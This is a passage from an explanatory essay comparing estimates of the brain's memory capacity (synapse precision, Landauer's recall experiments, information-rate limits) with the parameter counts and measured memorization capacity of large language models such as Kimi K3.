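The reconstructed block has a volume of 180 cubic micrometres and is not from a human. The human brain in Moravec's estimate, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about eight trillion times as large. Bartol and colleagues said that other brain regions needed measuring too, although they pointed to a reconstruction of mouse cortex in which paired spines also resembled each other. Karbowski and Urban's human data, from the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, fit the pattern they found in other mammals. This makes it less likely that human spines are very different, but it does not test the precision on which the 4.7-bit figure is based.

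The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, is a particular reason to doubt that one value of bits per synapse applies to the whole brain. Nowinski cites a count of 69 billion neurons there, about four-fifths of the brain's total. Karbowski and Urban found that spines in the cerebellum vary much less in size, relative to their mean, than those in the cortex and hippocampus, so their sizes use the available range less efficiently.

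The value may also change within one region. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that the number of bits a synapse could hold increased after researchers stimulated a pathway into the rat hippocampus to strengthen its synapses. The estimate of 4.1 to 4.7 bits is for synapses at one moment in a few rats.

### Synapses that repeat each other

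Multiplying the capacity of one synapse by the number of synapses assumes that each one stores something different. The matched pairs, which provide the evidence that synapses are precise, are a clear exception. The size of one spine can be nearly predicted from the size of its partner, so the second adds little information. According to the Salk press release, such duplication occurs about 10 per cent of the time in the hippocampus, so these pairs alone would not lower the total by much.

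Less obvious kinds of redundancy could matter more. Small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. Karbowski and Urban favour the view that long-term memory resides in the whole population of spines, where the loss of one connection makes no difference. A memory that survives the loss of any one synapse must be spread over several, so together they store less than the sum of what each could hold. AI Impacts cautions that other synapses may store no memories at all. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), neuroscience had no framework for measuring the information held in connections. The paper develops one for single synapses, pairs and larger groups in a simple model network.

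### What a network can retrieve

A synapse with 26 possible strengths can encode 4.7 bits, but it gives a network less usable memory than that. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how much information a model neuron could retrieve. The neuron received a series of random patterns, each of which changed its synapses, and later had to distinguish those patterns from new ones. Later patterns gradually overwrote earlier ones. With two strengths per synapse, enough to encode one bit, the best result for dense patterns was 0.115 bits per synapse. Adding more strengths increased this at first, but the benefit levelled off.

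Each pattern that a network only has to recognise can contribute at most one bit. Networks that must reproduce whole patterns can store more information. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) reports a simulated network that stored at most 0.64 bits per adjustable connection. It reached this maximum when it recalled half of the patterns without error, and storing more patterns reduced the total information stored.

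At 0.64 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses would give 8 terabytes of retrievable memory, and AI Impacts' synapse counts would give 14 to 26 terabytes. These simple networks may be poor models of the brain, but they suggest that structural capacity could be several times larger than usable memory. A computer that had to copy every synapse would still need the full structural capacity, including any precision that doesn't add to usable memory.

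### Storage outside synapses

The other objections mostly lower the estimate, but storage outside synapses could raise it. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes storage in synapses as a hypothesis that has guided the field since the psychologist Donald Hebb's work. Substantial evidence supports it. Synapses change when the sea slug *Aplysia* forms a memory, particular patterns of activity strengthen or weaken synapses for long periods, and mice that learn to fear a sound show strengthened connections in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. These experiments show that synapses take part in memory, but they do not rule out storage elsewhere. Samavat and colleagues accept that other biochemical and structural changes could add to their estimate.

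If Paul Hughes's suggestion about microtubules is correct, Moravec's total would rise to at least 10 petabytes. Duch made a good objection in the peer commentary: microtubules exist in all cells with a nucleus, so their presence in neurons does not explain why minds depend on brains. Moravec's reply, about the retina, defends only his speed estimate. For his storage estimate to cover every mechanism of memory in the same way, he would have had to start from measurements of how much people remember, as the psychologist Thomas Landauer did.

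## What people remember and what language models hold

Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes a 1986 study by Landauer, who worked at Bell Communications Research. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and compared the information that went in with the information that came out. He analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them minutes to days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which can pick up even a vague memory.

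People get some of these questions right by guessing, so Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material, and counted only the difference. He converted the result to bits and divided it by the time spent studying. The rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain how Landauer converted recognition errors into bits. If the brain stores each picture as a random string of bits, and the strings are short, a new picture will often match a stored one by chance, and people will often think they have seen it before. The rate of these errors therefore indicates how long the strings must be. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item, and two later studies, one of them with young children, gave results in the same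 range.

A person who stored two bits per second for 16 waking hours a day would accumulate about 3 × 10^9 bits, or 370 megabytes, in 70 years. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over 10^9 bits and thinks this is accurate only to within a factor of ten. Moravec's 100 terabytes is still several hundred thousand times as large.

Merkle notes that Landauer left out skills such as riding a bicycle, as well as working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Those omissions make the total too low. But the tests came within days of the study period, so multiplying by a lifetime counts much that people later forget.

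Landauer wanted to know how much storage a computer would need to mimic human performance. He asked, "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?" This is very close to the question behind Moravec's diagram. Merkle concluded in 1988 that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if people knew how to organize it.

### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information people learn about their language, which is one part of human knowledge. They defined this as the difference between a learner's uncertainty about the language before and after learning it. Their best guess for an adult English speaker is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.8 to 41 million bits.

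Word meanings make up 96 per cent of the best guess. The researchers assumed 40,000 words and idioms, and represented each as a point in a 300-dimensional space, at one bit per dimension. The sounds of the words take 400,000 bits, and the grammar takes about 700. The total therefore depends almost entirely on a rough model of meaning, though even the upper bound is only five megabytes.

The best guess for language comes to about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years, which a person would take 16 minutes to learn at Landauer's rate. Language therefore fits easily within Landauer's lifetime total.

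### Traffic and storage

In *The Computer and the Brain*, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that a brain conducts about 10^20 bits of nerve impulses in a lifetime, which is 125,000 times Moravec's figure. Over 10^11 neurons and two billion seconds, that is only half a bit per neuron per second, so it is a plausible amount of traffic. But it is a poor estimate of memory, because it counts everything that passes through the brain rather than how much the brain can hold at once.

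Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured the rate at which people use information in what they do. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts pressing a different key as information, because it changes the outcome, but leaves out small variations in how someone performs the task.

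Memory contests give similar rates. One record holder memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Another memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has 52!, or about 2^226, possible orders, so the rate was nearly 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's full list of rates runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading and speech near the top, so their "10 bits per second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Landauer's two bits per second is lower, as one would expect from ordinary people who were not competing.

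Zheng and Meister used their rate of ten bits per second to calculate an upper limit on how much a brain could learn. Learning at that rate day and night for 100 years would add up to about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under four gigabytes. They described this as the pace of a card-memorizing champion, but the champion's actual rate would give seven gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes, even if all three billion of its bases independently shape the brain. They concluded that a brain never needs to store more than about five gigabytes.

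One objection is that people may absorb much more than they can report. Zheng and Meister considered stories of photographic memory, including one about an artist who paints whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in only about four bits per second. They found one scientific report of a person who seemed to memorize images at about 100 bits per second, but no later study that supported it.

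They also considered unconscious learning. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning this takes only log2(180/40), or about two bits. This reasoning works for a simple fact about the whole visual field, but it is less convincing for learning faces or the violin, which involves many largely unrelated details. The five gigabytes are a reasonable limit on what people can deliberately memorize, but a less reliable one on everything the brain retains from experience.

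### How 10^9 bits and 10^14 bytes can both be right

Landauer's and Moravec's estimates measure different things. A 100-terabyte disk could contain 250,000 copies of the same 400-megabyte archive. An exact image of the disk would take 100 terabytes, but the disk would hold only 400 megabytes of distinct information. Similarly, specifying the state of every synapse in a brain could take 10^14 bytes, even if the brain retains only about 10^9 bits of what the person has read, seen and heard.

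On these figures, a brain has about 100,000 synapses for each bit that Landauer could detect. Zheng and Meister, who estimate that the synapses can hold about 50 terabytes, suggest that so much spare capacity would let the brain store information very inefficiently or redundantly. Inefficient retrieval like that in simple model networks would explain only a small part of the gap, because at 0.64 bits per synapse the brain could still retrieve tens of thousands of times more than Landauer's total.

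The brain also does not seem to keep many spare copies of its neurons. Zheng and Meister point out that just one neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field in the primate retina, and that a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in part of that field. Any redundancy would therefore have to come from how memories are spread over synapses. Many other synapses presumably control seeing, moving and speaking, which Landauer's tests did not measure.

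A computer that only had to behave like a person could leave out the redundancy and might need far less than 10^14 bytes. Language models offer some evidence on this, because they do part of what people do and their memory is easy to measure.

### Parameters, total and active

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its parameters are numbers, most of which determine how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed afterwards, so they act as the model's long-term memory.

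Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts. The network contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The total parameters are all those the model has to store, while the active parameters are those it uses for a given token.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that K3, which the Chinese company announced in July 2026, was set to become the largest known model with downloadable parameters, ahead of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion. In *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters*, Deutscher (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced in October, is a further-trained version of K3, and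 rounded its size to three trillion parameters.

K3 uses less than four per cent of its parameters for each token. This supports the doubt about Moravec's time constant, since a machine can evidently give good answers without running through its whole memory at every step. But the next token may need different experts, so the rest of the parameters must be quickly accessible. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more linked accelerator chips. A household that kept most of the model on a cheap disk could not expect the same speed.

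Kimi K3's downloadable files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. At four bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The files are larger partly because Moonshot kept some components at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists these components.

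### Estimating the size of closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated them by testing how many obscure facts each model could state correctly. A model must store a fact such as the year a particular museum opened, because it cannot calculate the year as it would a sum. If the plausible range is about 500 years, storing the right one takes about nine bits.

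Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after checking for ambiguity. He tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so he could use a closed model's score to estimate its size.

The estimates have a 90 per cent error band of about threefold in either direction. A model that Li put at three trillion parameters could have from one to nine trillion, and the brain would have between 11 and 100 synapses per parameter. He found several closed models plausibly larger than any open one in his study, but he had to extend the line beyond the data to estimate their size. Models that refuse to answer some questions may also be larger than estimated.

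The fit is close partly because of how Li chose the questions. Li dropped those that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which removes some of the evidence against a link between size and knowledge. Still, the method suits a comparison of memory. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in factual knowledge and active parameters only 41 per cent, so the total is the better number to compare with the brain's synapse count.

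### How many bits a parameter holds

It is hard to measure how much a model has memorized from ordinary text, because it can often predict a sentence it has never seen. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models on random strings. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorized them.

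Morris and colleagues measured memory by compression. If someone with the trained model can encode a string of 100 random bits in 30 bits, the model must hold the other 70. They trained each model on increasingly large sets of strings until the number of memorized bits stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity.

Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits when each parameter took up 16 bits of storage and 3.83 when it took up 32, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only nine per cent. As with synapses, the number of states one component can take is a poor guide to how much a network stores. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts instead and found a capacity of about two bits per parameter.

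At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, K3 would have memorized 5.6 to 10 × 10^12 bits, or 0.7 to 1.3 terabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity table of Morris and colleagues has 6.86 million parameters and K3 has about 400,000 times as many. K3 also stores most of its parameters in four bits each, so 3.6 bits of memorized information would fill nearly all of that space.

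The 3.6 bits are also a maximum, reached by training on noise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized details until they reached their capacity, then began to replace some of those details with general patterns. These patterns are also information, and a working model needs them, but this method does not count them as memorized text.

### Three comparisons with the brain

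The table compares K3 with Moravec's estimates for the brain and with Landauer's for what a person remembers.

| What is compared | Human | Kimi K3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses and parameters | 10^14 | 2.8 × 10^12 | Brain has 36 times as many |
| Storage for their values | 100 TB | 1.56 TB | Brain needs 64 times as much |
| Information retained | Somewhat over 10^9 bits | 5.6–10 × 10^12 bits, extrapolated | Model has thousands of times as much |

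The simplest comparison is between the number of synapses and the number of parameters, but the number of synapses is uncertain. At the higher range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, the brain would have 64 to 114 synapses for each of K3's parameters.

The 64-fold ratio between the brain's storage and the model's depends partly on how many bits Moonshot used for each parameter. If it had stored every parameter in 16 bits, the files would take up 5.6 terabytes and the ratio would fall to 18-fold, with little difference in the knowledge the model holds. Counting 4.7 bits per synapse instead of Moravec's eight would reduce the 64-fold ratio to 38-fold.

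The model's figure for retained information is larger than the human one, but the two are measured differently. Landauer tested what people had kept from a brief exposure, while the model's figure is an estimate of how much it could hold. The model has also seen far more text. In *Hostages*, Mordecki (2026) puts the training data of large models at around 10^13 words or tokens, and the number of words a person meets by adulthood at 10^8 to 10^9. This 10,000- to 100,000-fold difference is more than enough to account for the gap. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that a brain with the same exposure and enough time would run out of room.

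### Whether a parameter is like a synapse

The comparison by count assumes that one parameter does about as much as one synapse. This has some basis, since both set the strength of a connection, both change during learning, and each is the most numerous adjustable part of its system. Their storage figures are also close, but the similarity is weakened because they measure different things. The 4.7 bits for a rat synapse come from the number of distinguishable states, while the roughly 3.6 bits for a parameter are memorized information that the network can reproduce. Mordecki notes that people often compare parameters with synapses, and sees similarities in how brains and networks turn inputs into outputs, but he calls them very different objects.

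A computer can use the same parameter in many places. Zheng and Meister give the example of image-recognition networks, which apply one small set of parameters across a whole picture. An eye cannot do this and needs separate synapses at each point. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a neuron's type determines how it connects to others. A program could describe much of that wiring once and reuse the description. Tissue like this has far more synapses than the number of parameters a computer would need.

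In other ways, a synapse does more than a parameter. Its effect depends on the timing of signals, and it keeps changing throughout life, while a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. A program that reproduced these features and the brain's changing wiring would need several numbers for each synapse. The number of parameters equivalent to one synapse could therefore be well above or well below one, and it probably varies between parts of the brain.

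Li's results suggest that language models' knowledge of facts grows in step with their number of parameters, but their skills do not. He found no sign that newer open models know more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. But he writes that a model with seven billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion in 2023 on standard tests of general ability. Better training made up for the difference in size.

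K3 has one parameter for every 36 synapses in Moravec's estimate, and it scored 93.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Such tests cover only part of human ability and leave out physical skill. But they are evidence that a machine can do much of the intellectual work Moravec had in mind with less than a fiftieth of the memory he thought it would need.
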